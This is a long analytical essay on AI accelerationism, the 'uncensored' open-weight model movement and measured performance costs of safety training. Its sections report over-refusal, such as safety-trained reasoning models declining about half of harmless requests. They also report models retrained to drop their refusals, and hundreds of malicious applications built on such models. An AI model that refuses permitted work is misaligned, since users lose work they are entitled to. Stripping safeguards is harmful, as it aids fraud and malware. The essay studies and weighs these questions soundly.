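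The notes, which appeared in Beff's newsletter, start from the idea that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. On this view, life spreads because it does this well, and intelligence helps it find more energy. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence. Regulators have only simple models of this system and incomplete information about it. When they restrict a technology, people try a narrower range of things, and progress slows. The two writers concluded that people should let the system adapt and help it go faster.

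To argue for the value of variety, they relied on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose all the companies in a market start out equal, but half triple in size each year and the other half don't grow. The market doubles in the first year. By then the fast growers make up three-quarters of it, so its average growth factor has risen from 2 to 2.5. If every company had doubled instead, the average would have stayed at 2.

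But selection favors whatever grows, whether or not it is good for people. It also works only if the population survives its failures. Other companies survive when one goes bankrupt, but they might not survive an AI catastrophe. Turing wanted machines to be free to make mistakes, but people and machines can learn from a mistake only if someone is left to correct it.

The physics doesn't show what people ought to do, either. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should nourish younger living things. Even if the universe does favor faster use of energy, which would include forest fires, people can want something else.

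A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the main disagreement was over whether markets themselves keep AI in line with human interests. Markets punish a company whose product harms its customers, but they are much worse at preventing harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. They also can't punish anyone after a disaster that destroys the market.

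### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, brought these ideas to a much larger audience that October. He named Beff Jezos, bayeslord and David Deutsch among his "patron saints". Like them, he described the market as a form of intelligence, and argued that no central planner can know what buyers and sellers know. He wrote that a six-decade campaign against technology had gone by names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". On AI, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

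A writer for Fortune (2023) accused him of attacking straw men, asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The writer also asked about the lives that AI could end. The question about medicine is less damaging than it looks, because a pause in training general-purpose models would also delay their medical uses. His omission of the lives at risk is more serious.

If AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it six months for safety work would mean 500,000 more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16,000 would save the same number of lives on average. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 270. Andreessen could answer that delay doesn't lower the chance at all, perhaps because a rival will build the dangerous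 system anyway. But his case would then depend on that claim about a rival as well as on the deaths from delay.

*Effective obfuscation*, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, dismissed both e/acc and effective altruism as "a thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. Investors have a financial interest in faster development, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Goertzel had already argued that delay leads to deaths, that people learn more by building than by theorizing, and that small elites shouldn't control the technology. But he agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and he was open to a later pause. The accelerationists' appeal to thermodynamics was new, and so was the central role they gave markets. Enthusiasm for markets was older, since many Extropians had been libertarians. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate Shapira published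 years later, Goertzel recalled that their libertarianism had annoyed him because he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist".

Accelerationists often present the contest with China as a reason to hurry. Goertzel and Pitt had used rivalry between nations to predict that bans would fail, without saying which nation should win. Andreessen sided with the democracies, warning that technologically weak ones "lose to their autocratic rivals". He didn't name China, but it is the obvious candidate. Like the race example, his warning omits an important question, whether the democracies would control the AI they built first.

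### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Goertzel replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, making largely the same case as in 2010. He added that language models had shown that intelligence and values are linked in practice, because developers can influence a model's behavior through training. That shows that people can shape a model's values, but careless or hostile developers could also shape them badly. Goertzel now thought the greatest danger was fear, which might drive AGI work underground or lead to regulation that put a small elite in charge.

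In the later debate with Liron Shapira, who is much more pessimistic, Goertzel was less certain than his essays suggest. He said that a superintelligence might well develop compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he had tried and not quite managed to convince himself of this. He also agreed that AI could kill everyone, and said it wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do so, because faulty code connected to powerful weapons might be enough.

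That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, repeated Goertzel's old complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that critics accused them of work that would destroy the world, yet there was "no standard argument to respond to". They thought the new book came closest to such an argument. It is fair to ask critics for a clear argument, but the lack of one wouldn't show that the work is safe.

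Andreessen's firm still promotes his manifesto. On January 1, 2026, it reposted, under the label "Perennial", *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode in which the two discuss the manifesto.

### Accidents and lost trust

Critics of accelerationism reply that carelessness can also cause delays, because an accident may lead governments to intervene and customers to leave. Andreessen considers the failure to build more nuclear power plants perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and he blames excessive caution. But accidents caused much of that caution. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan temporarily shut down all its reactors, and Germany closed eight of its 17 within months and the last three in 2023. Even if both governments overreacted, a company in a hurry has to take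 such reactions into account. Accidents don't fully explain the shortage of new plants, though. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating and expanded, so the accident did far more damage to Cruise than to self-driving cars in general.

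In the race example, suppose that skipping safety work brings a one-in-three chance of an accident that delays the team by 12 months. The team then takes 28 months on average, compared with 30 months if it does the safety work. Skipping the work would be slower on average if the chance of such an accident were greater than one in two, or if the chance stayed at one in three but the delay were longer than 18 months.

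## The open-source case against built-in refusals

Andreessen's firm has also funded work by the developer Eric Hartford on chatbots that don't refuse requests, 404 Media reported. Hartford alters open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He and many others publish versions they call "uncensored", which answer requests the original models would decline.

Since late 2022, people inside and outside this movement have made four claims against built-in refusals and value training: users should decide what their own tools do, refusals block legitimate work, training a model to avoid subjects damages its reasoning, and training it toward approved opinions makes it less truthful. Only the last two claims are about harm to the model's thinking, and the first two could be true even if the training did not reduce its intelligence.

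### Ownership and legitimate work

The movement's best-known statement is Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, an essay from May 2023. By then, developers had trained many open models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models picked up its refusals along with its skills. Hartford thought they also picked up an American and politically progressive outlook. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group to have a model of their own. He called this "composable alignment", and argued that people need to start with an unaligned model to add the values they prefer.

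He also complained that refusals get in the way of legal uses, such as writing a novel whose characters commit murder or asking, out of curiosity, how a bomb works. He argued most bluntly from ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and car did what he wanted, and he saw no reason why a model on his own machine shouldn't.

Hartford conceded that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, so his case is mainly about software that people run themselves. His case doesn't depend on refusals making a model less intelligent. He wants models to be both intelligent and obedient, two qualities that Wiener saw as conflicting.

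The argument from legitimate work is sound within limits, because a novelist loses something when a chatbot refuses to write the villain. The argument from ownership is weaker when other people are at risk, since car owners still have to obey the speed limit. A model that always complies also reflects values, because its developer has decided that the user's wishes come first. One commenter asked Hartford how he could recognize a biased answer without relying on a bias of his own.

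### "Lobotomization"

Nous Research, which develops the open-weight Hermes models, came closer to a claim about intelligence. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) argued that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model. They wrote that putting guardrails in the model itself can result in "lobotomization of potential lines of thinking". Deutsch made a similar objection to limits on thought, though he was writing about general intelligences and not chatbots.

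Critics of built-in refusals worry that a model trained to avoid some subjects might also reason worse about others. For example, a model that has learned to avoid discussing a government's responsibility for a famine might skip the reasoning step it needs to explain why grain prices rose in a certain year. If this happened often, versions without refusals should do better even on tests unrelated to the forbidden subjects.

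The Hermes 3 results don't show that safety constraints make a model less intelligent. Nous built the largest version from Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared it with Meta's own assistant, which has the same base model. Hermes scored higher on nine tests and lower on eight. It led by 3 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and trailed by 9 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

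A year later, *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "neutrally-aligned" successor and a test called RefusalBench. The test has 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse, and a model scores higher the less it refuses. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 51.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. But even Nous didn't want a model that answers everything, so on requests involving harm to minors, human trafficking or suicide, refusing raises the score.

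The table compares two sizes of Hermes 4 with rivals of the same size, all writing out their reasoning.

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 405B | Cogito 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 74.3 | 42.2 | 57.1 | 15.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 46.8 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 32.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 40.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.1 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
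| Creative writing | 61.6 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 67.4 |

Nous built the smaller Hermes from a Qwen3 model, yet it did worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 assistant on 15 of the 17 tests other than RefusalBench. The larger Hermes refused far less than Cogito and was much better at math. Neither result is much evidence about how refusals affect ability, because the companies also used different training material in math, programming and everything else, and those differences probably matter far more. But anyone who credits the larger model's math score to refusing less also has to explain the smaller model's poor results.

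### DeepSeek-R1 and two altered versions

A better comparison starts from one finished model and changes mainly what it will discuss. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives an unusually direct estimate of how much refusals lowered its score on one test. R1 answered 63.7 percent of the test's short factual questions in Chinese correctly, compared with 68 percent for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek attributed the lower score mainly to safety training, which had led R1 to decline some of the questions. It estimated that R1 could have scored more than 70 percent without that training.

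So safety training lowered R1's score on that test by more than 6 points. There was no such loss on the English version, where R1 scored 30.1 percent and V3 scored 24.9.

The search company Perplexity then retrained R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the new model, reports that the change "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article on the release, the original censored about 85 percent of the sensitive questions in Perplexity's test, and the new version censored none. On three of four public tests of language and math, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percent.

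The exception was AIME 2024, another math competition, where Perplexity's version scored 79.8 percent and the original 80.96, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. DeepSeek had reported 79.8 percent for the original model, so two measurements of that model differed by as much as the two models did.

Microsoft made a third version and compared all three. Its *MAI-DS-R1* reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a test of math problems in Chinese, which qualifies Perplexity's claim. The loss came from training the model to refuse less. Retraining for any purpose can disturb unrelated skills, so a drop after safety training isn't necessarily caused by the safety constraints themselves.

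Microsoft trained its own version of R1 to answer the blocked political questions and to be stricter about harmful ones. It used about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and 110,000 examples of safe behavior and refusals. Despite these changes, the model matched R1 on general tests, and it produced less harmful content than either R1 or Perplexity's version. Both companies were testing their own products, and Microsoft had a reason to look for flaws in Perplexity's.

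Removing R1's refusals barely changed its math and general knowledge scores, so the refusals weren't limiting those abilities. But they made the model much less useful to anyone asking about Chinese politics.

### Leaving the safety lessons out

A model's test scores can stay the same after its refusals are removed even if safety training had lowered them. If the training had overwritten some of the model's knowledge and cut its score from 90 to 85, a version that later stopped refusing would still score about 85, because the lost knowledge wouldn't come back. To detect this damage, researchers have to train a model from the start without safety training.

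*Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an openly published recipe for post-training, compares supervised fine-tuning with and without the safety examples. Removing them left most skills roughly the same, and only the safety scores changed noticeably. This is the most direct evidence here against the "lobotomization" claim, though it covers a single stage of one recipe.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the refusals in safety-training examples to try to reduce over-refusal. The changes made a negligible difference to scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic.

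Training a model to refuse requests can lower its scores on capability tests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model trained to decline requests in a psychologically supportive way and to point people to outside help. Its MMLU score fell by about 4 points. When the model without this training was instructed to behave the same way, one version of the instructions lowered its score on a common-sense test by 5 points. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so that second drop can't be lasting damage.

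### Whether refusal is a separate part

Refusal may not be a separate layer that a developer can add or remove without changing the rest of the model. R1 1776's trouble with Chinese math problems suggests this, since removing a completely separate layer would have left its math ability unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the broader idea, that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations, as a hypothesis about particular models rather than a settled explanation.

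The tests are also poorly suited to detecting the damage that critics fear, because few math competition questions come near a forbidden subject. A model that had become worse at toxicology because it was trained to refuse questions about poisons could still get a perfect score. R1's political refusals are particularly easy to separate from its math ability, because algebra doesn't depend on Chinese politics. Separation is harder in virology, where knowing how a virus spreads can also help someone spread it deliberately.

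Small differences in scores are also weak evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a real gain or loss of 1 point could easily go unnoticed.

### Approved opinions and truth

Elon Musk's objection is about honesty. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that "training A.I. to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly" (Fortune, 2023). The following April he told Fox News that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and worried that ChatGPT's training was making it "politically correct". He also called for regulation of AI in the interview, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) noted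 that he gave no detailed examples of the untruthfulness he alleged.

His reasoning is plausible, at least at first. If people reward a model for approved answers, they reward falsehoods whenever those answers are false. The clearest case is China, whose rules require AI models to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and also to give true and reliable output. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the political aim tends to take precedence when the two conflict.

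Refusing to answer is different from lying. A chatbot that won't discuss a massacre is unhelpful, but it hasn't denied that the massacre happened. Perplexity's test counted evasive answers as well as censored ones, so its results don't show how often R1 said something false.

Perplexity's results also don't show whether American chatbots have a political bias. GPT-4o censored none of its answers to the sensitive questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5 percent, but Perplexity had chosen subjects that are censored in China. A fair test of Musk's complaint would use factual questions on which there is good evidence but American political groups disagree.

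A stronger form of the claim is that a model trained to repeat one falsehood becomes careless about truth in general. R1's results don't fit this well, because it avoided most questions on censored subjects or gave sanitized answers, and still solved 97.3 percent of the problems on a standard math test. Hermes 3's results support the critics a little. At all three sizes, it scored higher than Meta's assistant on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. The gap ranged from less than 1 point for the largest model to almost 5 for the smallest. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant also differed in the rest of their training, so more honest values are only one possible cause.

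Musk's alternative is itself a kind of value training, because someone has to teach a model to put truth first. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) reported that he thought it "might be the best path to safety" because an AI that wants to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. But people often harm what they study, including laboratory mice. Truthfulness also doesn't protect against misuse, since a correct recipe for a nerve agent is more dangerous than a wrong one.

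### Misuse

Hartford had GPT-4 write a rebuttal to his essay, which began with the risk of misuse. He published the rebuttal and granted that both sides had some validity, but called his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct". In the essay, he holds users responsible for what they do with a model, as they are for what they do with a knife or a lighter. That assigns blame only after someone has been injured, which does little to help the injured person.

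The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 411 of these applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30 percent of all the applications.

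These figures are counts of software, not victims. Some of the malicious programs may have no users, and some of their developers would have found another tool. But the figures show that some people who write malicious software want a model without refusals, as do novelists and the merely curious.

Nous's proposal to put guardrails in the surrounding system works when a responsible company runs that system, but a fraudster who runs the model at home can leave them out. Built-in refusals don't hinder him much either, because so many uncensored versions exist, though they may still stop people who don't look for one. Releasing an uncensored version is also hard to undo. Other people repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, and those copies stay online after the original is deleted.

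The weakness of uncensored models used to limit the harm they could do. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that two uncensored open-weight models were worse at writing malicious code and phishing messages than two older OpenAI models. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. If removing refusals barely reduces a model's capability, as Perplexity's results suggest, criminals get nearly the full benefit of each improvement.

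## What safety training has cost in measured performance

Since 2021, researchers who tested models before and after safety training have reported results ranging from small gains to a two-thirds drop in a model's score. The result depends on the model, the content of the training, and which earlier version is used for comparison.

### From lost time to lost points

The idea behind the term "alignment tax" was at first about delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term lists a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. In Christiano's 2019 talk, the earliest use of the phrase that Wiktionary records, the idea was about competence. By December 2021, researchers were using the phrase for points lost on standard tests of language models.

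Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, introduced the newer name "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability that they measured after safety training. The phrase was already in use by October 2024, the date of a post called *AI safety tax dynamics* that is listed on LessWrong's page on the alignment tax.

### Early measurements

The first measurement tested the effect of a prompt rather than safety training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each test question. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of the conversations showed it refusing a dangerous request.

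Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt, but the layout of the question affected scores much more. They warned that stronger measures might still reduce performance.

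OpenAI then found a real loss from training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The new model scored below GPT-3 on four public tests:

- SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text
- a test of translation from French to English

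The likely cause was forgetting. Training on customers' requests changes the whole network but doesn't maintain skills that those requests rarely use. The team therefore mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, so that the model was still trained on ordinary text prediction while it was being trained to earn higher ratings. This reduced the drop in performance on all four tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored lower on the other three. Penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point worked less well. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the ratings fell.

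Although InstructGPT's scores fell on four tests, people preferred its largest version to GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with its 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training run used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's, although Leike guessed that the whole project, including the staff and the raters, cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3.

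InstructGPT is weak evidence about the effects of safety training, although it is often the first example people give of the alignment tax. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its makers had not included harmlessness training. Its scores fell because it was trained to follow instructions.

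Bai's team, also at Anthropic, did train for harmlessness. Some of its crowdworkers asked the models for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models scored much lower after the training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt included no worked examples, and equally well when it included a few.

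Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer the tester wants. If they cancel the advantage from RLHF, the training probably taught the large models to understand the task rather than giving them new knowledge. The programming results support this interpretation. RLHF improved the largest model's code, but a base model with a suitable prompt did slightly better.

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities, and for large models they concluded that the answer was "an almost-categorical no". They warned that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. They also noted that their raters had talked to models with 52 billion parameters, so the training data may have suited the large models best.

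OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison on a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0. But post-training damaged the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right. On a sample of questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the average gap between the two grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Exam scores don't measure calibration, but it matters to anyone deciding which of the model's answers to check.

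Small models still lost some abilities. Lin and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, in what *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* calls the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. According to the survey, the model got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. InstructGPT had declined in similar skills. Lin's team also treated the problem as forgetting. Merging the models from before and after the training worked best as a remedy, though some loss remained.

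### Safety lessons for a reasoning model

The largest losses were in reasoning models. Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants on worked solutions that included the reasoning. That training had made the model much better at hard problems but much less safe. When Huang's team asked both models 1,000 harmful questions, the original Qwen assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent and s1.1-32B to 60.4 percent.

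The team then trained s1.1-32B further on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. For the first set, DirectRefusal, the team took harmful questions and refusals from an existing collection and inserted a short stock thought before each refusal. The second set was a sample from SafeChain, another group's collection, in which a model reasons at length before it responds.

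| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

All the figures are percentages. AIME and MATH-500 consist of math problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained by learning to reason. SafeChain lowered it by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. AIME has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point drop there amounts to three problems. Its drop on MATH-500 amounts to 21 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance.

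Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same assistant, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own way of reasoning. SafeChain lowered the score of the other, LIMO, by 8 points and did not make it safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

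These results contradict SafeChain, which reported that training on its examples improved reasoning on some tests. Huang's team used only 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 examples, and all 1,000 were harmful requests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The team concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But DirectRefusal training taught the model more than to refuse harmful requests. It also taught the model, 5,000 times, to respond to a question with a short stock thought. A model that picked up that habit would do badly at competition math even if the training had nothing to do with safety.

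### Replications in 2026

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of loss in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. One co-author had led the first study, so the replication isn't fully independent. The model averaged 57.8 percent on four tests before safety training. Afterward it averaged 18.5 percent with the DirectRefusal training set, 40.7 with STAR-1 and 21.1 with R1-ACT. All three sets raised its average safety score from 38 percent to at least 98. The larger s1.1-32B fell from 68.4 to 47.0 percent with DirectRefusal, on a slightly different mix of tests.

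Some of these scores are too low for lost knowledge to explain. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing would earn about 10 percent. The model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3 percent, so it must often have given no usable answer. The larger model's results are similarly odd. After DirectRefusal training, it solved 74 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 58 percent of a set of grade-school problems.

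There are at least two likely reasons. The first is that the researchers cut off each response after 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which penalizes a model that thinks at length. Even before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored half as high on MMLU-Pro as the ordinary assistant it came from. The second reason is over-refusal. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, the model declined about half the harmless requests in a test for over-refusal, using stock phrases from its training data. Xie and colleagues say these phrases are also why the model's answers to math problems shared so little wording with the original model's. A model that refuses an algebra problem performs worse on the test, but it may still be able to do algebra.

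Accuracy also fell as the amount of training grew, from 56.6 percent with 100 DirectRefusal lessons to 16.4 percent with 1,000. Yet ten lessons were enough to raise the average safety score from 38 to 89 percent, so most of the thousand added little safety. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much the lessons' wording differed from the model's own. With 600 lessons, it was 29.0 percent with the original wording and 66.4 percent when the model had first rephrased all of them. The rephrased lessons still taught refusal, so much of the loss came from how the originals were written.

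Other experiments in 2026 found much smaller losses. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied seven kinds of safety training to three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason by imitating R1. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in each model's average score on five tests of math, programming and general knowledge. The last column gives the largest model's average safety score, which was 65.8 before safety training.

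| Safety training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | Safety at 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² (the team's own method) | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 94.3 |
| Imitation of 100 examples | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 67.3 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 84.4 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | 82.1 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 | 75.9 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 | 87.2 |
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 | 73.9 |

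The median change in the 21 cases is a loss of 1.7 points. Three models improved slightly, but the smallest gains and losses mean little because one of the five tests is an AIME exam, where a single problem changes the average by two-thirds of a point. Larger safety gains did not reliably come with larger losses in performance. In the largest model, Alpha-Align caused the biggest loss but improved safety less than every other method except the brief imitation.

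Both studies trained models on STAR-1. Scores fell 17 points for Xie's model and 4 points for Sun's model of the same size. The two teams used different starting models and different tests, so the training data alone doesn't determine the loss.

Sun's team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, the one general test they reported for it, its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent. The paper describes its method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". That slightly overstates the result, but the drop of 1.3 points is far smaller than Huang's 31-point loss.

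In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters safer using only 30 training prompts. The model largely kept its accuracy on a set of math problems.

Training a model to reason can make it less safe and less helpful. Huang's figures show how large the loss of safety can be, and Latif and colleagues found a smaller one without any retraining. They tested four sizes of a Qwen model that users can switch between answering directly and reasoning first. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, in one case from 31.7 to 40.8 percent, though the increase in the largest model was small enough to be due to chance. Hu, Deng and colleagues report that models with 7 to 32 billion parameters became notably less helpful as they acquired reasoning skills.

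### Which "before" to use

After training on SafeChain, the reasoning model s1.1-32B averaged 56.3 percent, 7 points lower than before but more than 15 points higher than the Qwen assistant it was built from. The result can therefore be accurately reported as a loss or a gain, depending on which earlier model is the baseline.

Bai's team and OpenAI used base models as the baseline, so their comparisons include whatever a model gains from learning to follow instructions. GPT-4's nearly equal exam scores before and after post-training are consistent with safety training not lowering scores at all, but also with it lowering them by 3 points while the rest of post-training raised them by 3.

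Huang, Xie and Sun started from a reasoning model and added a further round of safety training. This keeps the benefits of earlier training out of the comparison, but it also attributes to safety training any harm caused by retraining a finished model. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same model an equally long round of training on harmless examples written in the same terse style. Xie's rephrased examples are a partial substitute for this test, and they suggest that style accounts for much of the harm.

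The comparison that best fits the argument about safety and intelligence is between two assistants trained identically, except that one never saw the safety examples. The Tulu 3 paper reports this comparison for one stage of training and found most skills roughly unchanged. This kind of comparison is the rarest of the three because it requires training a model that nobody intends to release.

Even with a sensible baseline, the formula used can overstate the loss in performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. Suppose safety training has no real effect, and chance raises the measured score by 2 points in half of all experiments and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1 point because each drop counts as 2 and each rise counts as zero.

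The best baseline may depend on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between two chatbots should compare the finished products, and doesn't need to know which stage of training made one of them worse. Someone who claims that safety itself limits intelligence has to show that the model would have been more capable without safety training.

### From small experiments to company models

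Huang's DirectRefusal training covered only safety and took ten minutes on eight chips. The team called its procedure a simplified version of how companies make reasoning models, and the simplification probably matters. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness that was also meant to keep "refining its reasoning capabilities". A model trained on math and safety together is less likely to lose its ability at math.

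Companies' models are also larger, and some evidence suggests that larger models lose less performance from safety training. On the three tests that Xie's team gave both of its models, DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. That fits what Bai's team had found four years earlier. But in Sun's experiments, STAR-1 lowered the larger models' scores more than the smallest one's, so size doesn't reliably prevent the loss. Xie's team tested nothing above 32 billion parameters and said that larger models still needed study.

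The few measurements from full-scale training show much smaller losses than the academic experiments. GPT-4's exam scores didn't fall. DeepSeek attributes R1's loss of more than 6 points on Chinese factual questions to refusals, not forgotten facts. R1 lost 1.3 points on general knowledge in Sun's run, but that was also an academic project and used only about 15,000 examples.

Developers choose which results to publish, which weakens this evidence. A company that found a large loss in performance would have good reason to fix it or keep quiet about it, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check. The published tests also rarely cover the subjects that models learn to refuse.

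The academic losses are more relevant to people who do their own safety training. Someone who downloads an open reasoning model and uses a thousand stock examples to teach it to refuse is doing almost exactly what Huang's team did, and should expect similar damage.

### Whether ChatGPT got worse in 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4, then the strongest model behind ChatGPT, had become lazier or less intelligent since its release in March. Some blamed safety training. On July 13, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, replied on Twitter: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He said each new version was smarter than the last and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily.

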